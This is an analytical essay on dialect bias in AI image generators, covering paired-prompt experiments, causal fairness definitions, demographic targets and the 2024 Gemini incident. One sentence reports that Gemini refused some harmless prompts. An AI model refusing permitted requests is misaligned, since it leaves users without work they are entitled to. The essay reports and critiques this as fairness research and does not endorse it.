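Another objection is that each picture makes almost no difference, even if patterns can be harmful. In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) discusses a similar case in which many people have a mild preference for neighbours of their own race. Their choices about where to live may together cause great social harm, even though each choice looks permissible. Arneson notes that none of these choices has to be wrong on moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences.

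Like a single house buyer, an individual user does nothing wrong by asking for one picture of a doctor. The comparison doesn't extend to the developer. Thousands of house buyers decide separately, and none of them controls the result, whereas a developer makes one decision about a model that may produce millions of pictures and can measure their distribution before releasing it. The developer should therefore be judged by that distribution rather than by the effect of a single picture.

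But this reply works only if the pictures together cause real harm. The harm to users could be repeated effort, which is easy to measure, but the harm to later viewers has to be a change in their beliefs or behaviour, and the evidence for that is thin. Williams and colleagues write that repeated exposure to harmful imagery predicts discrimination, hostility and the justification of violence, citing three sources and presenting no new data. One of these sources, Amodio and Devine (2006), measured people's implicit racial biases and how these related to their behaviour, but did not test the effect of repeatedly seeing stereotyped pictures.

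Research on search engines is more relevant. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) altered the share of men and women in image search results for various occupations, which slightly shifted viewers' estimates of how many women do those jobs. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched for pictures of occupations came away with stronger gender bias than people who searched for text. Both experiments support the claim that pictures can change beliefs about who does which jobs. However, they concern gender rather than skin tone, and neither shows that the pictures led anyone to treat another person worse.

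If the same thing happens with skin tone, the argument from exposure applies more to the default than to the dialect shift. In the invented example, viewers saw dark-skinned doctors in about 16% of pictures with the shift, compared with 15% without it, because few people asked for doctors in AAE. Doubling the default share would change what viewers see far more than removing the shift. The shift itself would make the share of dark-skinned people differ between doctors and party guests, which could lead viewers to expect dark-skinned people in some places and not in others.

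## Does dialect describe the picture or only the person asking?

When someone asks for a "brinjal" and gets an eggplant, the generator has responded to dialect in an unobjectionable way, because the word describes what should be in the picture. If the same word also made the cook holding the eggplant look Indian, the generator would be responding to what the word suggests about the person who typed it. A single word can have both effects, so someone can object to one without objecting to every influence of dialect.

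### Prompts that are nearly synonyms

Paired prompts are easier to match in meaning when they differ in a noun than when they differ in grammar. In one pair from Williams and colleagues, "A person who camps in the winter, but they forgot their tent" becomes "A person who be camping in the winter, but they forgot their tent". "Camps" usually describes a habit, as habitual "be" does, but captions often use the same tense for a single moment, as in "A man climbs a ladder". So the MAE prompt could describe one trip, while the AAE prompt describes a habit. An illustrator might reasonably give the habitual camper well-worn boots.

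The double negative has a similar problem. Williams and colleagues define it as a second negation that intensifies the first, so a picture of a meeting that "won't never end" may need to show wearier faces than a picture of one that "won't ever end".

These differences do little to weaken the skin-tone result. A pair of prompts can test whether dialect changes skin tone as long as nothing in their meaning bears on skin tone, and camping often has no bearing on it. The same pairs would be a poor test of whether dialect changes people's clothes, equipment or expressions, because the prompts' meaning could cause those changes.

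Zhou and colleagues first removed words that are unique to a culture and have no standard equivalent, because such words can't be paired. They then had dialect speakers check that the remaining pairs matched in meaning. But the removed words are the ones with which a dialect adds the most to a picture, so results from paired prompts are least informative about the cases where dialect matters most to the description.

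### How a model can respond to the writer

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) study how models infer a user's background from the wording of a question and tailor their answers to it. Their example is "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American user, who probably means a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a user who is more likely to be British and mean a black and white one.

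They represent this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The text can affect the response by two routes:

text → meaning → response

text → inferred background → response

Implicit personalization occurs when the inferred background affects the response. Formally, there must be two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

Here Y is the response and B is the background that the model infers. "Do" means that a researcher sets B directly rather than just observing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator drew a dark-skinned doctor in 15% of images when it took the user for an MAE speaker and in 40% when it took the same user for an AAE speaker, although the request meant the same thing. That would be implicit personalization. A change from 15% to 15.1% would also count, because the definition covers effects of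 any size. It also doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

Jin and colleagues could not set B directly, because they didn't know where a language model stores its guess about the user. They used what they call indirect intervention:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as MAE speaker and AAE speaker.
2. Take a prompt written in the style of the first.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the second, keeping the meaning the same.
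4. Collect the model's response to each version.
5. Repeat this with many prompts and test whether the responses differ by more than chance.

If the responses have scores, the test takes the difference within each pair and randomly flips the signs of these differences thousands of times. If background had no effect, the real average difference should be similar to the averages after flipping. For free text, the test rates the similarity of each pair of responses from 0 to 1 and checks whether the median falls below a chosen threshold.

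The *DrawL* experiment used much the same design for images. Both studies depend on the third step, because if the rewriting changes the meaning, an effect of meaning will look like an effect of background. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it fairly minor because models can rewrite text well.

More recent work has tried to change the model's guess about the user directly. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three language models to detect which group each model took the user to belong to, then used the classifiers to steer the models. Steering towards a group that the user had stated worked well, even after a conversation full of stereotypes about another group. Steering towards "no information" worked poorly, and some answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often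 than before. A reliable "no information" setting would help research on dialect by showing what a model produces when it assumes nothing about the writer. Researchers would also have to adapt the method to dialect and to image generators, because the study tested language models and its cues were foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

### Three case studies

Jin and colleagues applied their method to three situations, which they chose because personalization seemed good in one, bad in another and mixed in the last:

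| Case | What differed between the prompts | What they measured | Their view of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural adaptation | American or British words and spellings | Similarity of answers to 1,650 questions | Good for the user |
| Education | Standard American English, AAE or English with typical learners' errors | Quality of essays on 518 exam topics | Harmful |
| Echo chamber | A true or false belief that the user stated | Accuracy of answers to factual questions | Pleasing to the user, bad for society |

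All seven models passed the test for personalization on cultural adaptation, with average similarities between 0.83 and 0.85. Jin and colleagues say that GPT-4 personalized most, but its average similarity of 0.85 was tied for the highest, which suggests that its answers changed the least. The result would also be more convincing if it were compared with the similarity of two answers to an identical prompt, since those can differ too.

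The education case is the closest to dialect shift. Jin and colleagues conclude that only one model, Alpaca, wrote essays of different quality for different kinds of English, but their own figures show significant differences between Standard American English and AAE for five of the seven models, including GPT-4. All five meet the stricter significance threshold of about 0.017 that the study used, instead of the usual 0.05, because it compared three pairs of styles. Alpaca had by far the largest gap, at 0.79 on the essay scorer's scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.30 for the other four.

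Of the five models, GPT-4 and Alpaca favoured one dialect, while Llama2-13B and two versions of Vicuna favoured the other. It is hard to tell which group was worse for AAE speakers, because the paper subtracts the scores in one order when it explains the general method and in the opposite order for this case.

The rewriting may also have caused some of the gap. GPT-4 translated the exam topics into AAE, and in the printed example "Use specific reasons to support your answer" became "Why you say that?" A model told to give specific reasons may well write a higher-scoring essay. That part of the gap would then come from the lost instruction, not from the model's idea of the writer.

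In the echo-chamber case, a user might say that the earth is flat and then ask whether vaccination causes autism. When the stated belief was false, accuracy fell by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points in six of the eight models. GPT-4, for example, fell 7 points from 89%. Alpaca lost fewer than 3 points and GPT-3.5-Instruct showed no significant change, but both were right less than 28% of the time to begin with. A stated belief is part of the prompt's content and a much more explicit cue than a missing "is", so we can learn little from this case about how models respond to dialect.

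### Three moral questions

A positive test shows that personalization is present, not whether it is acceptable. To decide that, Jin and colleagues propose three questions, each based on a school of moral philosophy:

- Consequentialism judges actions by their results. Does the tailored response do more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period?
- Deontology judges actions by duties and rules. Does using the person's background for this purpose break any law or regulation, for example on privacy or discrimination?
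- Contractualism asks which principles people could agree to. After wide discussion, do people accept this use, and have users been informed and asked for consent?

The question about deontology is narrower than deontology itself, since many legal acts break a duty to someone. A developer who followed every regulation could still have disrespected AAE speakers.

For "brinjal", all three questions have the same easy answer. For a doctor whose skin tone depends on the user's grammar, we mainly learn from them what we would need to find out. They also require us to accept or reject personalization as a whole in each application, although a single prompt may contain some cues that should affect the picture and others that shouldn't. Researchers in causal fairness address this more directly by judging each route of influence separately.

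### Judging the route of influence

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, A is the person's group, X is whatever else the system observes about them, and U is the set of background factors that don't depend on the group. On the right-hand side, the group changes from a to a′, along with everything that follows from it, but U stays the same.

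"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggression score, plus 2 if they belong to the group. If a member and a non-member both score 5 for liking red cars, the member's aggression score is 3 and the non-member's is 5, so charging them the same is unfair to the member. Deleting group membership from the data doesn't help, because the insurer needs it to subtract the 2.

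The wording of a prompt similarly depends on both what the user wants to see and the dialect they speak. A fair generator would infer what the user wants and base the image only on that. Like the insurer, it can't do this by ignoring dialect, because it has to recognise an AAE usage to interpret "whip" as "car".

The graph by Jin and colleagues has no arrow from inferred background to meaning. Yet in their example, the spelling of "color" helps the model identify which ball "football" refers to. The model therefore has to infer something from dialect to understand the request, but it only needs to identify the variety of English in the prompt, not the race of the person who wrote it.

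Counterfactual fairness rules out too much when applied strictly. If a Black woman asks for a picture of herself, the right picture depends on her race. A generator that produced the same picture whatever her race would meet the standard, but the picture could fail to look like her.

Kusner and colleagues also describe a version that exempts some of the routes by which an attribute can affect a decision. They illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women were rejected more often overall because they tended to apply to more competitive courses. If we regard the choice of course as the applicant's own, we can accept gender's effect through that choice and still object to any direct effect on the decision.

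In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call a factor like the choice of course a resolving variable, meaning that group membership affects it in a way we accept. A proxy is a feature closely linked to the group, and we think it should not affect the outcome. Their examples include names and the languages people speak at home. A sceptic objects to every route from group to outcome that doesn't pass through a resolving variable. Someone with what the paper calls the benevolent viewpoint objects only to routes that pass through a proxy.

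On their definition, a system avoids proxy discrimination if changing the proxy makes no difference to the distribution of outcomes:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here R is the output and P is the proxy. This definition suits dialect because researchers can change the dialect of a prompt but can't change a user's race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys several other definitions, based on different combinations of statistical links, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly right.

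Dialect can affect the picture through the meaning of the request or through the writer's identity, so it makes more sense to label each route separately than to label dialect as a whole. Dialect is a resolving variable when it acts through meaning, which needs no further justification, and a proxy when it acts through identity, which does. Treating all dialect as a proxy would require a generator to ignore whatever habitual "be" adds to a request, while treating it all as a resolving variable would excuse any stereotype that came with the dialect.

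Usage statistics alone can't show which route a system follows. Suppose a company's records showed more pictures of dark-skinned people for AAE prompts than for other prompts. AAE speakers might be asking for more pictures of themselves, or their grammar might be changing how other people look in the pictures. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, the same observed data can fit two causal explanations, one that involves discrimination and one that doesn't. Paired prompts are useful because they change the wording deliberately.

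### Who decides that two requests are the same

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, apply the idea to text by swapping words that name a group. A filter for abusive comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their standard, counterfactual token fairness, requires the scores f(x) and f(x′) of such a pair to differ by no more than a small amount ε:

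|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

They make an exception for pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which they call asymmetric counterfactuals. Only the first is a common insult, so the two should get different scores. Which pairs qualify depends on the task and the culture, and they don't think a perfect rule is possible.

Garg and colleagues also tested "blindness", which replaces every identity word with the same neutral marker. This guarantees equal scores for the swapped words, but it also erases the difference within the asymmetric pairs. A system that rewrote every prompt into MAE before generating an image would have the same weakness. It would remove the writer's dialect, but also lose any meaning that MAE expresses less well.

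Swapping words also avoids a philosophical problem. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has questioned whether it makes sense to imagine changing someone's race while keeping the rest of their life the same, since race is a social category tied to so much else. Garg and colleagues reply that they change words rather than people. Williams and colleagues did the same, so their experiment is well defined, but their results concern how a model treats a wording and only indirectly how it treats the people who use it.

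Someone still has to decide when two prompts are close enough to deserve similar results. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, faced the same problem with people, such as applicants for credit. Their rule is that outcomes may differ only as much as the people do:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their chances of each outcome are. Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose it.

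The rule can be adapted to prompts. Suppose a panel that included AAE speakers rated the difference between two prompts about a doctor at 0.02, but the share of dark-skinned doctors in the images was 15% for one prompt and 40% for the other. That gap of 0.25 would far exceed the limit. The panel would have to rate each visible feature separately, though, because the difference between "camps" and "be camping" might justify different boots but not different skin tones.

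### When the writer is in the picture

The case for letting a writer's identity affect a picture is strongest when the writer is one of the people in it. The prompts "me and my sister finna swim at the beach" and "a doctor who finna perform a surgery" contain the same dialect feature, which is equally good evidence about the writer in both, but only the first describes a scene that includes the writer.

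Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people who write prompts in MAE have dark skin, compared with 60% of those who write them in AAE. Let w be the probability that the person in the picture should have the writer's own skin tone. If dialect tells us nothing about the skin tone of anyone else, the shift that it supports is

w × (60% − 20%)

| Prompt, with the same AAE wording | w | Supported shift |
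|---|---|---|
| "Me and my sister" at the beach | 100% | 40 points |
| "My neighbours" at a barbecue | 50% | 20 points |
| "A doctor" in surgery | 5% | 2 points |

The 5% allows for the occasional surgeon who wants a picture of herself. A generator that shifted by 25 points for all three prompts would shift too little for the sisters and more than twelve times too much for the doctor. These figures show only what the dialect is evidence for. A developer might still have the generator ask what the sisters look like instead of guessing.

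This is a problem for anyone who defends the *DrawL* shift as a sensible reading of the prompt. None of its prompts was about the writer, so w was presumably close to zero throughout and dialect justified hardly any change in skin tone. Yet "finna" produced a very large change.

The generator may have learned the link from captions on people's pictures of themselves and their friends, and then applied it to strangers. Researchers could test this by putting the same dialect features into prompts about "me" and prompts about "a person". If the shift was the same size for both, the generator would not be distinguishing the writer from the subject.

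Quoted speech is different because the dialect belongs to the character, whoever wrote the prompt. If the prompt asks for a comic strip in which a doctor says "We finna start", the dialect is part of the doctor's description. It therefore supports some shift toward darker skin, although not everyone who speaks AAE has dark skin. Williams and colleagues suggest showing a fellow speaker when a prompt is in AAE. That suits the comic strip, but in their own prompts the narrator used the dialect, and nothing indicated how the person in the picture talked.

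### Whether meaning and identity can be separated

There is a serious objection to letting dialect influence an image through meaning while requiring a reason for influence through identity. A choice of dialect also has social meaning, such as warmth or toughness. If that is part of what a prompt means, someone could argue that darker skin in the image is too and needs no further justification.

One test is whether the user could rule out the inference without contradicting themselves. "A pale doctor who finna perform a surgery" makes sense, so dark skin isn't part of what "finna" means. But "skis on a shop floor" makes sense too, and it is still reasonable to add snow when a prompt just mentions skis. Allowing only what the words strictly mean is too severe for image generation, where the model has to fill in so much.

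A better test is to imagine learning who wrote the prompt. If the writer turned out to be a white speaker of Ozark English, "be camping" would still describe a habit, and a "brinjal" would still be an eggplant. But "done" would no longer give us much reason to expect a dark-skinned doctor, because it was evidence about the doctor only through what it suggested about the writer. Statisticians would say that the writer's identity "screens off" the dialect from the doctor's skin color.

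The test also covers a generator that infers nothing about the user but has learned to draw darker skin after "finna". Jin and colleagues' definition, read strictly, would not count this as personalization, because the generator doesn't infer the user's background. But the link would still be informative only because of who tends to write that way, so it would need the same justification.

The line between meaning and identity is fairly clear for objects, actions and skin tone, but not for mood and style. "Finna" may sound informal, and a generator might produce relaxed poses or the look of a phone snapshot in response. Some of that informality would remain whoever wrote the prompt. But a word that sounds casual to an outsider may be ordinary to someone who uses it every day, so even the informality depends partly on who is writing and who is reading.

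Some users also choose a dialect to describe someone. A novelist might write a whole prompt in AAE because the book's narrator speaks it and should look like a member of that community. The dialect is then part of the description, as it is in the comic strip, but the generator can't detect this from the wording. To learn how often this happens, researchers could ask people who write prompts in AAE what they expect the people in the picture to look like, and why, before showing them any images. If most had no particular skin tone in mind, the wording alone would not justify the shift.

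## Which mix of people should the output be compared with?

Suppose a generator shows dark-skinned people in 10% of its images for MAE prompts and in 30% for the AAE versions. A developer could remove this dialect shift in more than one way. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that 5% of all prompts are in AAE:

| | MAE prompts | AAE prompts | Shift | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
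| Now | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 11% |
| Lower the AAE figure | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Change both figures | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |

Invariance requires only that the two figures match, so it can't tell these solutions apart. It would also allow 0% for both.

We also can't tell from the gap between two prompts which one gives the wrong result. If 10% is the right share, the AAE images are wrong. If 30% is right, the MAE images are wrong, and if 20% is right, both are. To decide, we need a target for how often different kinds of people should appear when the prompt doesn't specify this.

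The mix of people a model produces by default is a poor baseline. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 both produced almost only white people for prompts such as "a person", but Gemini produced mostly women and GPT mostly men. These results can't both match the same population, so some of the default mix must come from how each company built its model.

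### How the default changes with status

A generator has many defaults, because the mix of people it shows depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) generated headshots for 30 occupations with Realistic Vision, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. For high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, fewer than 2% of the images showed people with either of the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The share was 18% for middle-status jobs such as nurse and bus driver, and over 48% for low-status jobs such as janitor and farm worker.

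A test for dialect shift could miss this pattern. The generator would pass if 2% of surgeons and 48% of janitors were dark-skinned for both AAE and MAE prompts.

Some of the difference may reflect who does these jobs. Maurya and colleagues removed that explanation by keeping the job the same and changing only the income of the person's family. They asked three commercial generators for ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, such as a barista from a "high income family" or a "low income family". Each request came in a loose version and a stricter one, which asked for a neutral expression, a plain background and no make-up. This gave 2,520 portraits. GPT-5 mini then scored each face on the Monk scale, and the researchers counted tones 1 to 5 as light:

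| Generator | Light-skinned, high income | Light-skinned, low income | How much darker the low-income faces were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% | 1.54 steps |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 1.61 steps |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 0.79 steps |
| All three | 96.4% | 69.4% | |

The stricter wording narrowed the gap slightly for every generator, but by no more than chance could explain.

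When the researchers tested GPT-5 mini on real photographs, it was off by nearly one step on average. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits. It would be a bigger problem if the model rated people's skin as darker because they wore cheap clothes, and the researchers didn't check its accuracy on generated images.

Maurya and colleagues point out that skin tone and income are related in many societies, and they don't claim to know the ideal mix. But Gemini's result is hard to defend as realistic, because it produced no dark-skinned person for any high-income prompt, even though the list included local job titles from Asia and Africa, such as "boda boda driver" (a motorcycle taxi driver in East Africa).

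In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) looked beyond income to 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions and homelessness. They generated 50 images of each with three versions of Stable Diffusion and measured skin lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), counting 60 or below as dark. Average lightness fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in the newer SD XL, and they concluded that newer versions link stigma more strongly with dark skin.

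Their own comparison group casts doubt on that conclusion. Images of "a person" with no stigmatised identity darkened almost as much, from 66.8 to 58.3. The average gap between stigmatised and other people was under one point in both versions, so most of the change was a general darkening of the model's output.

Poverty was the clear exception. For a person who is "working class or poor", lightness fell from 61.2 to 38.1, about 20 points below the figure for "a person". Every other category in SD XL stayed within about five points of that figure, apart from prompts that named an ethnic group, and people without a high school education came out lighter. The poverty figure rests on a single prompt and 50 images, but it is consistent with the income study and suggests that SD XL associated dark skin with poverty in particular, not with low standing in general.

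People often associate AAE with low income as well as with race, so some of a dialect shift could come from the association with income. Researchers could check this by adding "from a high-income family" to both prompts in a pair. If the gap in skin tone shrank a lot, class would be part of the explanation.

SD XL's images also showed people who looked more alike. For most of the identities, the skin tones differed so little that viewers might not notice any variety. A target therefore has to describe the whole spread of people, because a model could match an average skin tone by generating the same medium-brown face every time.

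Researchers also have to specify which people in each picture they count. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2025) had the chatbot write short scenes about pastors, judges, rappers and poets, and then illustrate them with DALL-E 3. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men, a clear result even though the study was small and Ferreira classified the images alone. But women appeared in the background of 17 of the pastor images and 12 of the judge images, so counting everyone would have made the results look much more balanced by gender.

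### Matching present statistics

Researchers have mostly compared generators' output with real-world statistics or with equal shares for each group. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) surveyed this work and found the targets "largely undefended". Researchers pick a target, measure how far the output is from it and call the difference unfair, without explaining why that target is the fair one.

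There is a good case for comparing the output with statistics on who lives or works in a place. They give developers a standard that doesn't depend on their own taste, and pictures that match them won't mislead viewers about the people there. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) gives the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo. If the pictures are to be realistic, the people in them should resemble each city's population.

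But most prompts don't name a city. Ferreira argues that a generic scene such as "a technology conference" has no correct mix, because a conference in Silicon Valley and one in Nairobi would draw different crowds. Researchers often use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as Ferreira did. These are convenient, but a user in Nairobi has no obvious reason to accept them as the standard.

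An Indian English prompt gives some reason to expect a scene in India, and so to compare the output with India's population. But AAE and MAE are both American varieties, so matching national figures would give the two prompts the same target and would not support a shift between them.

Some statistics are unsuitable for comparison even when it is clear which place they should describe. Nizam and Davis decided against using arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because such records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. They rejected poverty rates for similar reasons. Employment figures are less suspect, but past exclusion affects them too.

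Population data is also hard to compare with generated images because governments count people by race or ethnicity, while researchers measure the images by skin tone. In an example from Nizam and Davis, GPT-4o estimated that 55.2% of doctors are white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% from other groups. Those figures don't convert neatly into skin tones, since "Asian" alone includes people at both ends of the scale.

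### Equal shares

A developer could avoid these difficulties by giving every group the same share. This needs no census and doesn't copy past exclusion. It also gives users from each group the same chance of seeing someone who looks like them. Nizam and Davis fall back on equal shares where no reliable statistics exist, as with "a smiling person".

If the target is an equal share for each group, it depends on how we divide people up. If each of the six Fitzpatrick types gets an equal share, the two darkest types make up 33% of the images. If each of the ten Monk tones gets an equal share, dark-skinned people make up 40% when "dark" means tones 7 to 10 and 50% when it means tones 6 to 10. Maurya and colleagues use both definitions in the same study. The choice of scale and cutoff can therefore move the target by 17 percentage points.

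In their survey, Smith and colleagues object that equal shares ignore how common each group is, which would be odd for a street in Tokyo. They add that a developer can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly. Ferreira's images show how that could happen, since women could make up half of the people in a set of courtroom pictures without any of them being the judge.

### Deliberate over-representation

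A more ambitious target is to show a group more often than it appears in reality, at least for a time. The argument is that people have already seen thousands of pictures of white doctors, so a generator that only matched the statistics would not change their expectations. Showing more dark-skinned doctors could help correct those expectations and make viewers notice the imbalance.

Suppose 5% of the doctors in existing photographs are dark-skinned, and generated images make up a fifth of the pictures of doctors that people see. To bring the overall share to 20%, the generator would have to show dark-skinned doctors in 80% of its images, since 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. Few users who ask for "a doctor" would expect that, and someone who relied on those images could conclude that dark-skinned people face no exclusion from medicine.

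The policy also needs an end date, and it isn't clear who would set it. An advertiser or a charity can decide to over-represent a group in its own campaign and answer for it. The developer of a general-purpose generator would be making that choice for every user, usually without telling them. This objection would be weaker if the developer announced the policy and users could turn it off.

### A target the user chooses

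Nizam and Davis avoid picking a target and let the user do it. Their system works in four steps:

1. The user chooses equal shares, the statistics for a particular place, or their own percentages.
2. If the user wants statistics, GPT-4o supplies them, with sources and a confidence score.
3. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin".
4. It divides the images among these prompts in the chosen proportions.

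With a target of equal shares, the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30% of the images for high-status jobs. The method also moved the results towards equal shares in the three other generators tested. The size of the improvement is less certain, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the error for high-status jobs in DALL-E 2 fell from 0.0371 to 0.0168, a drop of 55% rather than the 80.3% reported in the paper.

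Some earlier methods overshot their targets. EntiGen aimed to show the darkest skin types in a third of images but showed them in 77.9% of images for high-status jobs. Nizam and Davis think this is because captions often mention dark skin and rarely mention light skin, so the generator responds strongly to descriptions of dark skin and hardly at all to descriptions of light skin. Dividing up the images in advance limits this problem.

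The approach could also reduce dialect shift, because the user's grammar would affect skin tone less if every prompt named one. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a strong cue such as "finna" might still have some influence.

The main weakness of user control is that most people probably won't set a target, so the developer still has to decide what they get. A user could also ask for white doctors only, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge. And the people who later see the pictures have no say in the choice. User control handles differences between users well, but developers still need a defensible default.

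### What people say they want

One way to choose that default would be to ask people. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) did this for gender with 719 people in the United States, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity.

Participants first estimated the share of men or women in six groups: chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers (the study's word is "kindergartner"), thieves and terrorists. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people suffer from depression, disguised the purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of one of the groups. Each picture showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and participants chose the mix they thought most appropriate.

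| Mix that the participant chose | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what they believed the real mix to be | 26% |
| Only the more common gender, though they believed the group was mixed | 14% |
| More of the less common gender than of the other | 12% |
| Equal numbers | 5% |

Most of the remaining answers were close to the participant's own estimate, and some people may have forgotten what they had said. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. Richter and colleagues conclude that people want generated images to match reality as they see it.

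The results for chief executives don't fit that conclusion so well. For this role, 64% of participants chose a picture with fewer men than they believed there were, 18% matched their estimate and 12% chose more men. Forgetting would push answers in both directions, so it can't explain this imbalance. Most of the 64% still wanted a male majority, but a smaller one than they believed existed. None of the study's three standards (matching reality, equal numbers and over-representation) covers this compromise, yet it was the most popular answer for the one high-status business role in the experiment.

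"Reality as they see it" also differs from actual demographics. Participants thought about 20% of chief executives were women, while the figure for the 500 largest American companies is about 10%. If pictures help form such beliefs, as experiments with image search suggest, a generator that produces skewed images could gradually lead people to prefer them, and those preferences would then appear to justify the skew.

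The findings may not hold for skin tone. Someone may be content with mostly male firefighters and still object to doctors who are nearly all white. Choosing a group photograph of ten people also differs from asking for a picture of one doctor, which is how many people use these tools. Richter and colleagues say that preferences can't settle what is ethically right, and that developers who depart from those preferences should be open about their reasons.

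### When the prompt settles the facts

These targets apply only to what the prompt leaves open. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini app went beyond this limit by drawing racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google switched off the app's ability to generate pictures of people, which it had introduced three weeks earlier.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. The app had also become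 too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

The mistake in Raghavan's account was to apply a target for open requests to a request that history had largely answered. "A doctor" is an open request, so the account doesn't support the conclusion that developers should leave the default alone. For the soldier, the right picture is the same whether the user writes in AAE or MAE, so a change with dialect would be a factual error.

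The two kinds of request are hard to tell apart, and rules based on particular words do it badly. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people" in spring 2024, the system expanded the prompt to "a diverse group". It made no such addition for "rich people", and the people it drew showed little ethnic diversity. DALL-E 3's diversity measures also seem not to have worked on Ferreira's longer prompts. If developers write such rules with MAE phrases in mind, an AAE prompt may fail to trigger them, and a measure meant to improve the default would then create a new dialect shift.

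### How close is close enough

A target is of little use without a rule for when a generator has met it. Smith and colleagues found in their survey that most studies report how far the output is from the ideal but not what distance would be acceptable.

A test with too few images can fail a generator that matches its target. If the target is 25% dark-skinned people and any result from 20% to 30% passes, a generator whose true share is exactly 25% would fail by chance about one time in five with 100 images. With 1,000 images, it would almost never fail.

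Developers could publish both the target and the rule. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes tests for banned content and biological risks and ways to trace images, but gives no target or figures for the mix of people the model shows. OpenAI may have such figures internally, but unless it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether a skewed result is a fault or a decision.

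People who disagree about the target may still agree about whether a figure should go up or down. The generator discussed earlier shows dark-skinned people in 10% of images for MAE prompts and 30% for AAE prompts. If the target were 12% based on statistics, 33% based on equal shares or 50% based on over-representation, the MAE figure would be too low in every case. The AAE figure would be far too high by the first target, slightly too low by the second and much too low by the third. The argument for raising the MAE default is therefore stronger here than the argument for lowering the AAE figure, even though the AAE figure is the one that a test for dialect shift would flag as unusual.

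## Do dialect speakers get worse or more demeaning images?

People who disagree about which faces a generator should show can still agree that someone who asks for a car should get a car. A model may fail on a dialect word because the word was rare in its training data, but the user still gets the wrong picture. A model also can't adapt to a dialect that it misinterprets. Worse service for dialect speakers is therefore hard to defend, and the open questions are how common it is, what causes it and whether the fixes have side effects.

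### How much accuracy a dialect word costs

Zhou and colleagues tested how often models generate the wrong picture using DialectGen, a set of 4,200 validated prompts in MAE and five other dialects: African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They started with 1,126 words from dialect dictionaries and kept some of them. GPT-4o wrote scenes using the mainstream equivalent of each remaining word, and the researchers then swapped in the dialect word. Short prompts generally have six words or fewer, such as "brand new kicks". Detailed prompts have nine or more, such as "a little girl wearing a pair of stylish white kicks".

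They ran the prompts on 17 image and video models and used an automatic scorer, VQAScore, to rate how well each picture matched the request. The scorer always compared the picture with the MAE wording, even when the generator had received the dialect wording, so it didn't need to understand the dialect itself. The drop for each pair is

drop = (score for MAE prompt − score for dialect prompt) ÷ score for MAE prompt

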